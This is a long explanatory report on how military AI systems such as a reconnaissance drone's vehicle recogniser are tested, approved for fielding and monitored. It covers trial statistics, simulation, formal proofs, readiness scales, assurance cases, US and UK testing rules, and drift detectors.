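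Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (2.996 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

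Armed forces have the same difficulty with rare but serious errors. To show that a weapon's target recogniser selects a civilian vehicle in fewer than one attack in 10,000, testers would need 29,956 trials without such an error. No test range could stage that many, so the claim has to rest partly on other evidence or on a safeguard outside the model.

### Forty-eight combinations of conditions

Those 59 flights support a claim only about the mix of conditions in which they were flown. Suppose the drone has to work over four terrains, in three kinds of weather, at two light levels and with two sensors. That makes 48 combinations, and testing each one 59 times would take 2,832 flights.

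Such a test would also be almost impossible to pass. A system that was 99 per cent reliable in every combination would fail about 28 times in 2,832 flights, and its chance of never failing would be less than one in a trillion. But 59 flights in randomly chosen combinations would be too few. If the system always failed in one combination and never in the others, testers would miss the fault 29 per cent of the time.

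Combinatorial testing reduces the number of trials by covering every combination of a few conditions at a time, rather than every combination of all the conditions. The drone's conditions form 44 pairs, such as "forest and fog" or "dusk and thermal camera", and the 12 flights in this table include every pair at least once.

| | Clear | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | Day, colour camera | Dusk, colour camera | Day, thermal camera |
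| Forest | Dusk, colour camera | Day, thermal camera | Dusk, colour camera |
| Town | Day, thermal camera | Dusk, colour camera | Day, colour camera |
| Desert | Dusk, thermal camera | Day, thermal camera | Dusk, colour camera |

Covering every combination of settings for any three conditions takes 24 flights. This method saves more trials as the number of conditions grows. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, but six trials can include every pair of settings. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite studies of ordinary software in which interactions among six or fewer inputs triggered most failures.

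The method assumes that a bad combination will cause a failure when testers try it. That is reasonable for ordinary software, which usually fails every time it receives the same input. But if a model fails on one foggy forest flight in five, a single flight will miss the problem 80 per cent of the time. The table also has no flight with the thermal camera in fog at dusk, when a truck and the ground may be at the same temperature. Chandrasekaran and colleagues stress that the results depend on how testers list the conditions. If nobody lists snow, the 12 flights will cover every listed pair but no pair that includes snow.

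A designed experiment can also measure how much each condition affects performance. Testers vary the conditions in combinations that let them separate the effects. If every foggy flight took place over forest, they could not distinguish the effect of fog from that of forest. The Air Force's test of its missile recogniser had the same problem.

If p is the probability of success, testers can fit a formula such as

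ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = baseline + terrain + weather + light + sensor

The model has only eight unknown numbers, whereas treating each combination separately would mean estimating 48 success rates. With ten flights in each combination, or 480 in all, 160 flights are in fog and 120 are over forest, and each flight helps to estimate four effects.

The formula assumes that each condition changes the odds of success by the same factor, whatever the other conditions are. Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 over farmland on a clear day, and that fog and forest each divide them by three. The formula then predicts odds of 11 to 1, or 92 per cent, for forest in fog. If fog makes the trees hard to see and the true figure is 60 per cent, the prediction will be badly wrong. Adding a term for each pair of conditions would fix this, but it would raise the number of unknowns from eight to 25 and so require more flights.

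A third approach is to let each combination borrow evidence from the others. If the drone succeeds on k of n flights in one combination, and the average success rate elsewhere is μ, a simple estimate is

(k + mμ) ÷ (n + m)

where m is the number of flights that the outside evidence is worth. With six successes in ten flights, an average of 90 per cent and m = 20, the estimate is 24 ÷ 30, or 80 per cent. This steadies estimates from small samples when the combinations really are alike. But if the drone truly succeeds only 60 per cent of the time in that combination, borrowing has hidden a serious weakness.

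These shortcuts are riskier for models than for most equipment, because a model's accuracy can change abruptly between similar conditions. The Department of Defense guidebook therefore advises developmental testers to place test points more densely, and over a wider range, than standard experimental designs would. The department's manual for operational tests requires testers to define the full set of conditions, collect evidence, and explain why the evidence supports a conclusion about all of them. It bases the scope of testing on an assessment of the risks and calls for testers to set standards for the test data, for example on how much they differ from the training data and how well they match real operations.

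The two standards can conflict. The guidebook warns that testing on data too similar to the training data reveals little about how a model will perform in new conditions, while a model may fail on very different data without testers learning much from the failure. Researchers are still studying how to measure similarity.

A sensible plan for the drone would start with the 12 flights to catch gross failures, then use a larger designed experiment to find the conditions in which it performs poorly. Testers would save some flights for combinations of conditions where the formula predicts success but an expert has doubts. They could then apply the zero-failure rule to the few combinations that matter most.

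### A thousand frames of one video

Video shot at 30 frames a second produces 1,000 frames in 33 seconds. Those frames may all show the same truck from nearly the same angle, so a model that labels one frame correctly will probably label the next correctly too. Because the frames are not independent trials, entering n = 1,000 into the zero-failure rule would greatly overstate the evidence.

A standard formula for the precision of an average gives an idea of how much. If ρ is the correlation between the results of any two frames, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones, then

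effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 frames provide as much information as two independent trials. With ρ = 0.1, they provide as much as about ten, and so would a million frames of the same scene. Filming a second truck in another place would add far more information than filming the first for another minute.

Whole flights can be dependent too. If a unit makes all 59 flights in one week at one range, they share the same ground, the same few target vehicles and much of the same weather. Testers should count separate flights as separate evidence only to the extent that these things vary. They should also count whatever the claim is about, so a claim about finding vehicles should be based on the number of different vehicles in the trial.

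Independent trials can still be unrepresentative. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) notes that much contractor and developmental testing takes place in controlled settings, which may leave out the complications of real operations. Even trials that match the usual mix of weather and terrain can be misleading, because an enemy can choose the conditions in which the system performs worst, as Russian units did when they advanced in fog. When an enemy can choose the conditions, the system's lowest success rate across them matters more than its average.

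### What counts as a failure

A reliability figure also depends on what testers count. Suppose they fly a drone 60 times over 600 vehicles in total. Its model misses 30 of them, spread over 20 flights, and on three of those flights a miss leads the unit to a wrong decision.

| Definition of failure | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A missed vehicle | 30 of 600 | 95% |
| A flight with at least one missed vehicle | 20 of 60 | 67% |
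| A flight on which a miss leads to a wrong decision | 3 of 60 | 95% |

All three figures are correct, but a commander who wants every vehicle on a road reported should use the 67 per cent figure. Developers who can choose the definition after the test will be tempted to use a different one.

The definition of failure has to include false alarms as well as misses. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a chemical-weapons detector whose contractor is rewarded for detecting as many attacks as possible. Training will then penalise missed attacks heavily, and the detector may raise so many false alarms that troops cannot use it. The guidebook also warns that standard scores combining both kinds of error almost never match what a commander needs. Testers and users have to decide together how many false alarms are acceptable for each additional detection.

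Testers must also set a time limit for answers, since a correct label for a truck may be useless once the truck has gone. They must also decide whether handing a hard case to the operator counts as a failure. It may count as a success if a drone's operator is attentive, but the same system could hand over so many cases that the operator has no time to check them.

The rules for discarding trials matter almost as much. Suppose a unit flies a drone 64 times and discards the five failures because of "unusual weather". The remaining 59 successes seem to satisfy the zero-failure rule, although the drone succeeded on only 92 per cent of its flights. Testers should write down the valid reasons for discarding a flight in advance, and apply them to successful flights too.

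To score a trial, testers also need to know the correct answer. On a range, they know where they parked the vehicles, but field recordings often come without a reliable record of what was there. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe two ways to find errors without one. In metamorphic testing, testers change an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. If they brighten a picture slightly and the label changes from "tank" to "truck", at least one label is wrong. In differential testing, they give the same picture to several models and investigate any differences in the outputs.

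Computers can run thousands of these checks cheaply, but the checks miss consistent errors. A model that labels a tractor as a tank at every brightness will pass, and so will several models that all make this mistake. Testers also cannot use the number of passes in the zero-failure rule, because a consistent answer may be wrong and the altered pictures are not a fair sample of field conditions. The methods are best for finding faults that testers can then examine in properly scored trials.

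### New versions and old evidence

The zero-failure rule assumes that every trial tests the same system. If developers retrain the model after flight 40, the unit has 40 successes for one version and 19 for another. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, retraining always changes performance, but nobody can generally predict how or by how much. Even retraining on the same data may produce a different model, because training involves chance. The test results therefore apply only to one set of weights and the hardware and software around it.

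Throwing away all the old evidence would be wasteful if the change was small. Testers can give it a weight w between 0 and 1:

effective trials = w × old trials + new trials

If the old version completed 299 flights without a failure and w is 0.5, the new version needs 150 failure-free flights of its own to support the same claim of 99 per cent reliability. Choosing w takes judgment. A new label on the operator's screen might justify a value near 1 for a test of image recognition, while training the system on a new sensor might justify one near 0.

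A cheaper check is to run the old and updated versions on stored recordings. If their outputs differ on 200 of 10,000 images, analysts can concentrate on those 200 to see whether the update fixed old errors and whether it introduced new ones. This check will not find errors that both versions share.

Frequent updates also make it more likely that a version will pass by luck. Suppose developers submit 20 versions, each exactly 95 per cent reliable, and testers give each one 59 new trials. There is a 63 per cent chance that at least one version passes without a failure. If testers reuse the same images, developers may also gradually adjust the model to them. Testers should therefore report every attempt, keep their own images secret and keep adding new ones. Under the Department of Defense manual, the independent test set is expected to grow over time.

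### What simulation can add

Live flights are expensive, even without a crew. CNAS recommends that the Pentagon adapt its test safety rules to the different risks of uncrewed systems, which would make testing more efficient. But a unit could not fly thousands of missions against realistic air defences under any rules, so testers also need simulation.

The Department of Defense guidebook quotes advice from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, to explore thousands of cases in simulation and then use live tests to check that simulated and real behaviour match in extreme cases. Some simulations give artificial pictures to the model alone, while others connect the drone's real computer to an artificial world. The guidebook warns that testers may miss important failures unless they run the actual software on its intended operating system and processor. Such tests take longer. At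 12 minutes a run, Yuan and Kurdahi's estimate for their driving tests, 2,995 runs would take about 25 days on one set of equipment.

Testers can combine many cheap, simple simulations with fewer detailed ones and a small number of live flights, but a success in a simple simulation should count for less than a success in a real flight. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation* explains that the results are hard to combine in practice because contractors, developmental testers and operational testers have different goals and work at different levels of realism.

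The larger difficulty is that a model may react to details the simulator leaves out. For example, Camus and colleagues' radar recogniser did worse on real images when the simulator left out echoes between vehicle and ground, although a person might find the simulated images convincing with or without them.

Testers therefore have to validate the simulator for its intended use. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) requires them to compare simulated results with live results under matching conditions, across as much of the operating envelope as possible. They may not use live data that went into building the simulator, because a simulator fitted to ten flights will reproduce those ten.

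Before collecting live data, testers must also calculate how many flights they need, which statisticians call a power analysis. Suppose the simulator predicts two failures in 100 flights but the true rate is seven in 100. If testers make 100 live flights and reject the simulator when six or more fail, they will catch the error about 71 per cent of the time. If they make only 30 flights and reject it when three or more fail, they will catch the error about 35 per cent of the time. Agreement between a simulator and a few live flights is therefore weak evidence that the simulator is right.

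More simulated runs cannot make up for this. After a million runs with a success rate of 98 per cent, the statistical uncertainty is only about 0.03 percentage points. But if the simulated fog is too thin and the true rate is 93 per cent, the result is still five points too high. More runs reduce statistical error but not systematic error, and the manual requires estimates of both.

Testers can use physics to calculate how a bomb will fall from an untested height, but they can't calculate how a model will label a new kind of camouflage. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) covers the use and validation of simulations in general. The department's AI guidebook says such methods cannot validate a simulation for conditions where there is no live data and the system may behave very differently. For those conditions, simulation is more useful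 for choosing what to test next than for replacing the missing trials.

The AI guidebook, published in February 2025, also described simulations as not yet ready for testing AI in the context of a mission. GAO, the congressional audit office, has recommended repeated testing with digital twins, simulations that engineers keep matched to a particular real system. As of March 2026, the Pentagon planned to revise its weapon test policies by the end of the year.

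### What a mathematical proof can cover

Testing checks only some inputs, whereas formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined set. Suppose a network with one internal unit takes an input x that can be any number from 0.4 to 0.6. The unit computes the larger of 0 and 2x − 1, and the network outputs 1 minus that result. Since 2x − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, the unit's result lies between 0 and 0.2, and the output lies between 0.8 and 1. This proves, without any testing, that the output is at least 0.8 for all of the infinitely many possible inputs.

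Verification tools do the same for larger networks by following ranges of values from layer to layer or by searching for an input that breaks the rule. The work grows quickly with network size. The Department of Defense guidebook cites a tool that in 2018 verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 units. Later tools can handle larger networks, but a vision model may have hundreds of millions of weights. Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but the drone's computer rounds its numbers.

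The hardest part of proving that a model is reliable is stating the property to prove. An engineer can specify that a picture's label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 1 per cent, and a tool may be able to prove it. This proof is useful against small disturbances, but it doesn't cover snow or a new viewing angle, and the unchanged label may be wrong. Proving that the model recognises every tank would require a definition of the set of all pictures of tanks, which nobody can write.

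Proofs are more practical for simple software around the model than for the model itself. Engineers might prove that a limiter rejects any command from the model to leave the permitted area. Unlike the record of test flights, that proof would remain valid after the model was retrained, as long as the limiter stayed the same. It would still depend on correct position data, which an enemy can falsify by spoofing.

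## Who decides that a system is ready, and by what criteria?

Somebody has to decide whether the evidence from tests, simulations and proofs is good enough to justify giving a system to soldiers. For most military technology, officials start from a maturity rating between 1 and 9.

### Technology Readiness Levels

The rating comes from Technology Readiness Levels, a scale NASA developed. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principles behind a technology. At level 7, engineers have demonstrated a prototype in an operational environment, and at level 9 the finished system has worked successfully in real operations.

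Suppose the developers lend the reconnaissance drone to an infantry battalion for two weeks in July. Its model labels 95 per cent of vehicles correctly, and the drone reaches level 7. In January, the same model's accuracy falls to 45 per cent in snow. The rating was still valid under the scale, because level 7 requires a demonstration in an operational environment, and farmland in July is one. A strict reviewer could object that the drone reached level 7 only for summer, but a single number cannot show that.

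In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) trace the problem to the technology readiness scale's origins in hardware. A radio that works in one valley will probably work in the next, but a model can do well in a demonstration and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. The scale also doesn't assess the quality of that data or whether operators understand the system well enough to know when to trust it.

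A readiness level is still useful for ruling systems out. If the drone's software has only run on a laboratory computer, a commander can tell without statistical analysis that it is not ready.

### Readiness levels for machine learning

*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin and colleagues, 2021) keeps a numbered scale but changes what a team must do to move up it. The scale covers models, data pipelines and software modules as well as whole systems. Before each step up, reviewers check the work against written requirements, a risk calculation, and standards for code and testing that rise with each level. The team also fills in a summary card and an ethics checklist, and each level has its own data tasks. The reviewers change as the work matures. In an earlier version of the scheme, *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* (2020), the head of the research team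 is the only reviewer at level 0, the brainstorming stage.

A system's level is that of its least mature part. If a drone's camera and radio are both at level 9, its model at 7 and its file of enemy vehicle types at 4, the drone is at level 4. Averaging the four levels would give 7.25 and hide the part most likely to cause trouble. The rule would have suited the targeting process behind the Minab strike, where the weak part was an old database.

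The lowest rating among the parts is best treated as an upper limit on the system's rating, because mature parts can still fail when combined. A camera and a lidar can both be at level 9 while a bent mount points them in different directions. The scheme allows reviewers to rate the combination separately, but the result is still one number, and a commander cannot tell from it whether the drone works in snow.

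### Five gates

Browne, a US Air Force test pilot, and Bailey, of the National Intelligence University in Washington, propose five criteria to supplement the levels. A system has to reach a minimum standard on each, so a high score on one cannot make up for a low score on another. The table applies the criteria to the drone.

| Gate | What the drone's evaluators would check | What somebody still has to decide |
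|---|---|---|
| Alignment: the system pursues the commander's goals within law and orders | Training did not reward the model for flagging as many vehicles as possible | How many trials without a violation are enough |
| Justified confidence: test evidence supports trust in the system | Results from flights in fog, at dusk and over camouflaged vehicles | How many misses and false alarms are acceptable |
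| Governance: people and procedures control the system throughout its life | Somebody tracks each version of the weights and can withdraw a bad one | How quickly that person must act on a complaint |
| Data readiness: the training and test data suit the task | Pictures cover the terrain, seasons and vehicles that the unit expects | How many pictures of each are enough |
| Human readiness: users and commanders can work with the system | Operators know the model's weak spots and reject wrong boxes in an exercise | What share of the wrong boxes they must catch |

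The data gate would have caught the problem with snow. Browne and Bailey use nearly the same example, a drone model trained only on summer pictures, and would give it a low data rating for winter. Evaluators could have found the gap by checking a list of the training images before anyone flew the drone in January. The alignment gate adds less here, since software that only draws boxes has few ways to pursue the wrong goal. It would matter more if the drone chose its own route or targets.

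The framework's weakness is in its last column. Browne and Bailey expect somebody to define thresholds for alignment and concrete indicators for governance, but don't supply them. One suggested milestone for human readiness is "X%" of operators qualified, with X left open. They write that a language model that invents facts in 10 per cent of trials would not be ready, but they don't say what rate would be acceptable. They also don't use the framework to score a real system.

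They give few definite numbers. One appears in an example of a rule that engineers might prove mathematically: a weapon will not fire unless the model is more than 99 per cent confident that the target is hostile. Such a proof would guarantee the model's level of confidence when the weapon fires, but would not limit how often the model is wrong. The Air Force's missile recogniser was highly confident even when it was mostly wrong, so a confidence threshold is not a reliable safeguard until testers have checked that the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

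A single threshold would not suit every system, because an error rate of 5 per cent may be tolerable in a tool that suggests where to look and intolerable in one that controls a weapon. But somebody has to set the threshold for each system, preferably before the tests. Otherwise two honest evaluators can look at the drone's results on the same 300 pictures of snow and disagree about whether it passes.

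The framework also lets commanders field a system that only partly meets a criterion if the need is urgent, they know about the shortfall and they take steps to reduce the risk. This flexibility is sensible, because a drone that cannot recognise trucks in snow is still useful in summer, and withholding it until winter pictures arrive could cost lives. However, Browne and Bailey would treat some failures, for example in alignment or confidence, as reasons to stop.

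The danger is that people may ignore a known shortfall. CNN's sources said that commanders in the Iran campaign bypassed warnings about old target data. A waiver for the drone would be safer if it named the officer who approved it, barred flights over snow and expired on 1 November. Browne and Bailey suggest caveats, such as a ban on use in a certain condition, but they set no expiry date and do not settle who may grant an exception. They want an independent team to do the assessment to counter developers' optimism.

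### Assurance cases

An assurance case connects evidence with a decision more explicitly. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, define it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. Several of them work in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the department's adoption of AI. In their framework, the main claim of every assurance case is that the system will do its job within its defined scope, without unacceptable risk, for as long as it is in use.

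That claim is too broad to test directly, so developers divide it into smaller ones. For the drone on daylight flights over farmland without snow, part of the case might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would weaken the argument |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds at least 90 per cent of armoured vehicles | Flights over vehicles that the developers had never photographed | All the flights took place at one range |
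| The system reports them in the right place | Reported positions compared with surveyed ones | Nobody jammed the satellite signal |
| Operators reject most false detections | An exercise with deliberately wrong boxes | The operators were rested and expected a trick |
| The unit will not fly the drone over snow | A written order and a check before take-off | A commander can ignore both without telling anyone |

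A checklist records that the test flights took place. An assurance case must also include the reasoning in the last column, which explains why flights at that range are evidence about other farmland, so a sceptical reviewer can challenge a particular step in the reasoning.

Assurance cases can also reveal risks that no office has checked for. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that looks for ordinary software flaws and a safety board that checks a robot's mechanical parts. Both may approve the robot even though neither has tested whether a manipulated image could make it swerve dangerously. Putting all the evidence into one argument makes such a gap easier to see. It can also save time, because developers don't have to repeat tests or write slightly different reports for each office.

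The process has three phases. Developers first describe the system, write the claims, and agree with the people affected on how to review the case. They then test, fix and retest the system until those people accept the case. After fielding, they monitor the system and reassess it at regular intervals and after major changes. Acceptance therefore lapses if nobody keeps the case up to date, whereas a programme can cite a level on the older scale for years.

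Kapusta and colleagues do not say how accurate or safe a system must be, or who should fill each role. They leave the criteria to the developers, who have to find them in their own organisation's rules. Developers who want approval have an incentive to collect evidence in favour of their system, so the method works best when the reviewer is independent and has the time and data to look for evidence against the system.

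### What American and British rules require

In the US military, several people and offices share the decision that a system is ready. Users and planners write the requirements, including how well a model must perform. A programme manager runs development, and an operational test agency tests the system with typical users. For major programmes, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees those tests. An official called the milestone decision authority decides whether the programme moves to its next stage. After that, a commander decides whether to use the system on a given day.

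Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets out testing duties for systems with AI, including much of what Browne and Bailey propose. Test plans must include data cards and model cards, short documents that describe where the data came from and what the model can and cannot do. Testers must check whether users can predict the system's actions and notice when it leaves its operating envelope. The programme manager must give testers access to the training data and the model's technical details, and must state in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding.

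The manual sets no minimum accuracy. If the requirement for the drone is "90 per cent of vehicles", with no mention of snow, a conscientious tester can report poor results in snow, but the programme can still argue that it has met the requirement.

The manual also leaves a large gap by excluding generative AI (including language models) and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. It concentrates on supervised learning, the method of training on labelled examples that produced the drone's model. The Pentagon plans to revise its weapon test policies, which may soon change these requirements.

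Britain's closest equivalent is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a directive that the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It covers law, ethics and safety as well as testing. Each major defence organisation has to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee how it follows the directive. This makes it easier to tell who is accountable than under the American manual, which divides the duties among many offices. But the British directive has no universal pass mark either, so an accountable officer still has to judge how much evidence is enough.

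### The dispute over speed

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, issued a strategy to speed up its use of AI. The strategy calls for adopting new frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, within 30 days of their release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*, meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI, unless it is in a statute.

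The Pentagon argues that delay is itself a military risk. GovCIO quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering: "Speed defines victory in the AI era." Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that defense secretary Pete Hegseth named testing among the barriers that the department now treats as "operational risks". The strategy still calls for some evidence, telling the department to measure how new AI affects missions.

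The argument is strong when an opponent adapts quickly. When the drone's model met a new countermeasure every 12 weeks, three-week repairs kept its average accuracy at 82.5 per cent. Adding four weeks to approve each repair lowers the average to 72.5 per cent. Slow approval also leaves soldiers with old software. If a company replaces its language model every three months and approval takes nine months, the model is three versions behind when soldiers receive it.

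But the calculation assumes that every repair works, and a unit tests to find out whether it does. A hurried update that recognises the new camouflage but labels ambulances as troop carriers could do more harm than a four-week wait.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden administration memorandum and extended the policy across the defence and intelligence agencies. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption, though one of the new memorandum's four main policies is assurance, meaning that AI should be reliable, robust and controllable.

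Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, criticize the Pentagon for not building up its capacity to evaluate what it adopts, though they agree that many of the old barriers were long overdue for removal. The memorandum calls for assurance but neither assigns the work to an office nor funds it. It also gives agencies only about a month to deploy new models. In May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of companies allowed to supply frontier models for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in staff or testing facilities.

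Kane and Chaudhry also argue that rushed evaluation can slow adoption, because operators learn to distrust a model and work around it if nobody has established where it fails. The Pentagon could have answered such doubts with results from its priority AI projects, but by mid-August it had missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations and said nothing about the projects' status.

The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Kapusta and colleagues, writing partly from inside the Pentagon, also want faster fielding, and blame much of the delay on duplicated reviews and unclear requirements. The board can remove duplicate tests without reducing safety, but it can also remove the only test of a model in fog, which could reduce it. The board cannot waive the operational testing that federal law requires for major weapon programmes. It can waive department policy, which appears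 to be the basis for the manual's more detailed demands, such as a test set that developers have never seen.

The 30-day target also applies to the type of model with the fewest rules, because most frontier models are generative and the manual excludes generative models. A month is long enough to run many thousands of automated questions, but it is much less likely to be enough for a headquarters to train its staff, use the model in a realistic exercise, and find out which of the model's mistakes the staff miss.

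### The people who do the checking

In May 2025, months before the new strategy, Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The order also ended the office's contractor support within seven days. Hegseth expected to save 300 million dollars a year and make the armed forces more efficient. Staffing later partly recovered.

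The office had 173 weapon programmes on its oversight list in 2025. That is 1.4 programmes per post with the 126 posts, or almost six with the 30, although some of the posts are administrative. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit from the congressional watchdog, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors they had received more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. A work stoppage on one support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months.

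Staff also warned that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. GAO presents this as a risk, not as something that has already happened. The services' own test agencies still carry out the tests, but the smaller oversight office has fewer independent experts to notice gaps in a test plan, such as a lack of testing in winter conditions.

The CDAO has a similar shortage. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on 14 October 2026, examines how the Pentagon carries out "Responsible AI", its programme for making AI safe and trustworthy so that it can be adopted faster. The CDAO writes the guidance, and the services and agencies are responsible for applying it. In February 2026, officials knew of 378 uses of AI across the department and thought the true number was probably higher.

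Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that, by that month, the division in charge of the programme had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Of the 64 tasks in the programme's 2022 plan, 29 were unfinished in April 2026. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter specifying how often it should meet.

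The auditors also asked ten services, agencies and commands about one use of AI each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports that seven said somebody would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Six had identified operational risks, and four had not. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) adds that, according to the audit, the Marine Corps could not use the programme's tools on classified networks, and the Air Force complained that suppliers disclosed too little about their models' data and design.

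GAO cautions that ten cases are too few to represent all 378. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before the January strategy, so it cannot show what the strategy changed. It does show that some offices could not answer basic questions about their own systems before the timetable was shortened.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the division's staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both, although CDAO officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring.

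## How can anyone tell that a fielded model is failing?

In combat, a drone unit learns whether the model's label was right only if somebody gets a closer look, which may take days or never happen. A patrol may confirm that one "tank" was a tank, but nobody visits the many places where the model reported nothing. Because correct answers are late or missing, people usually watch for changes in the input data instead, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes.

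### What the pictures alone cannot show

Some failures come from concept shift, in which the probability of each true label for a given input, p(y|x), changes but the distribution of inputs, p(x), does not. Suppose the drone films 100 white vans a week and the model labels them all "civilian". In March, two of each week's vans carry troops, and in April 40 do. The vans look the same, so the model gives them the same labels with the same confidence. Its accuracy on vans has fallen from 98 to 60 per cent, but any calculation based only on the pictures and the model's outputs gives the same result in both months.

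Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even someone with perfect knowledge of the development data and the new pictures could not calculate an arbitrary model's accuracy without assuming enough about the shift to leave only one possible p(y|x), the probability of each answer given a picture. Every accuracy estimate made without correct answers therefore depends on such an assumption, stated or not.

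The assumption matters even when the pictures have visibly changed. The detector with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent raised 220 alarms per 1,000 objects in its test, and 82 per cent of them were right. In a new area, it might raise 475 per 1,000. If this is because tanks have become more common and now make up half of all objects, 450 of the alarms are right, or 95 per cent. If it is because the kind of picture that the detector flags has become more common, and each such picture is as likely to show a tank as before, only 82 per cent are right. The unit can't tell which explanation is true without checking some of the alarms.

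In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) showed the same limit experimentally. They ran two monitors side by side on medical data and changed the relationship between the inputs and the correct answers. The monitor that received the answers raised an alarm, but the one that received only the inputs did not.

### How a drift detector works

A drift detector can look for changes in the pictures caused by snow, a new camera or a new viewing angle. Engineers first store a reference sample, say 500 pictures from conditions in which the model works well. Raw pixels are hard to compare, so the engineers run each picture through the model and keep a few hundred numbers from one of its inner layers. These numbers, called features, summarise shapes and textures. At regular intervals the software extracts features from the latest 50 pictures and compares them with those from the reference sample.

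The comparison is a two-sample test, which estimates how often a difference this large would arise by chance if nothing had changed. A simple version measures the distance between the average features of the two sets. The software then splits all 550 pictures at random into groups of 500 and 50 and measures the distance again. Suppose it does this 999 times and four of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the original distance. The p-value is (4 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1), or 0.005. If the limit is 0.01, the software raises an alarm.

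This test assumes that the pictures are independent. Fifty frames of the same truck will differ from the reference sample because they all show one truck, so the unit should use one frame per vehicle. Also, if the reference sample is always last week's pictures, a model that declines slowly may never trigger an alarm.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on three shifts known to lower accuracy. Each detector was set to a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent and received 50 new cases at a time. The table shows how often six of them detected the shift.

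| What the detector uses | Heart patients, other hospitals | New set of everyday photographs | Tissue images, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier trained to tell new data from old | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| A learned distance between the two samples | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| The model's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Distance from the training data | 66% | 4% | 89% |
| Disagreement between models (Detectron) | 82% | 83% | 96% |
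| Disagreement between versions of the last layer (D3M) | 69% | 74% | 99% |

On the new photographs, three of these detectors did worse than an alarm that goes off at random 10 per cent of the time. The photographs differ only subtly from the training set, but the model makes more mistakes on them.

D3M, which Nguyen and colleagues designed, checks the model instead. It generates many slightly different versions of the model's last layer, all plausible given the training data, and counts how often each version's labels differ from the original model's. It raises an alarm if the largest disagreement is higher than almost all those it measured on familiar data. D3M suits a small drone because it needs no training data on board and no retraining, whereas Detectron needs both. But its results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points on the heart patients. It can also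 miss a good decoy, because all the versions may label it a tank.

A drift alarm also doesn't show whether the change does any harm. Leest and colleagues propose reproducing the change in data with known answers. If the drone's pictures have become darker, engineers can darken their stored test pictures in the same way and measure the accuracy. They first have to find out whether dusk or a failing sensor darkened the pictures, since the two have different effects. In experiments with simulated faults, separating real changes in the population from faults in the data pipeline generally gave better estimates of the model's current accuracy and of how much a repair would help.

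### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Operators can estimate a model's accuracy from its own confidence. If the model is well calibrated and its average confidence on this week's pictures is 80 per cent, about 80 per cent of its labels should be right.

Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so engineers have to adjust them first. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities. If the score is z₁ for "tank" and z₂ for "truck", then

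confidence in "tank" = e^(z₁/T) ÷ (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T))

With scores of 4 and 1, the confidence is 95 per cent when T is 1 and 82 per cent when T is 2, but the label stays the same. Engineers choose the T that makes average confidence equal to accuracy on labelled validation pictures.

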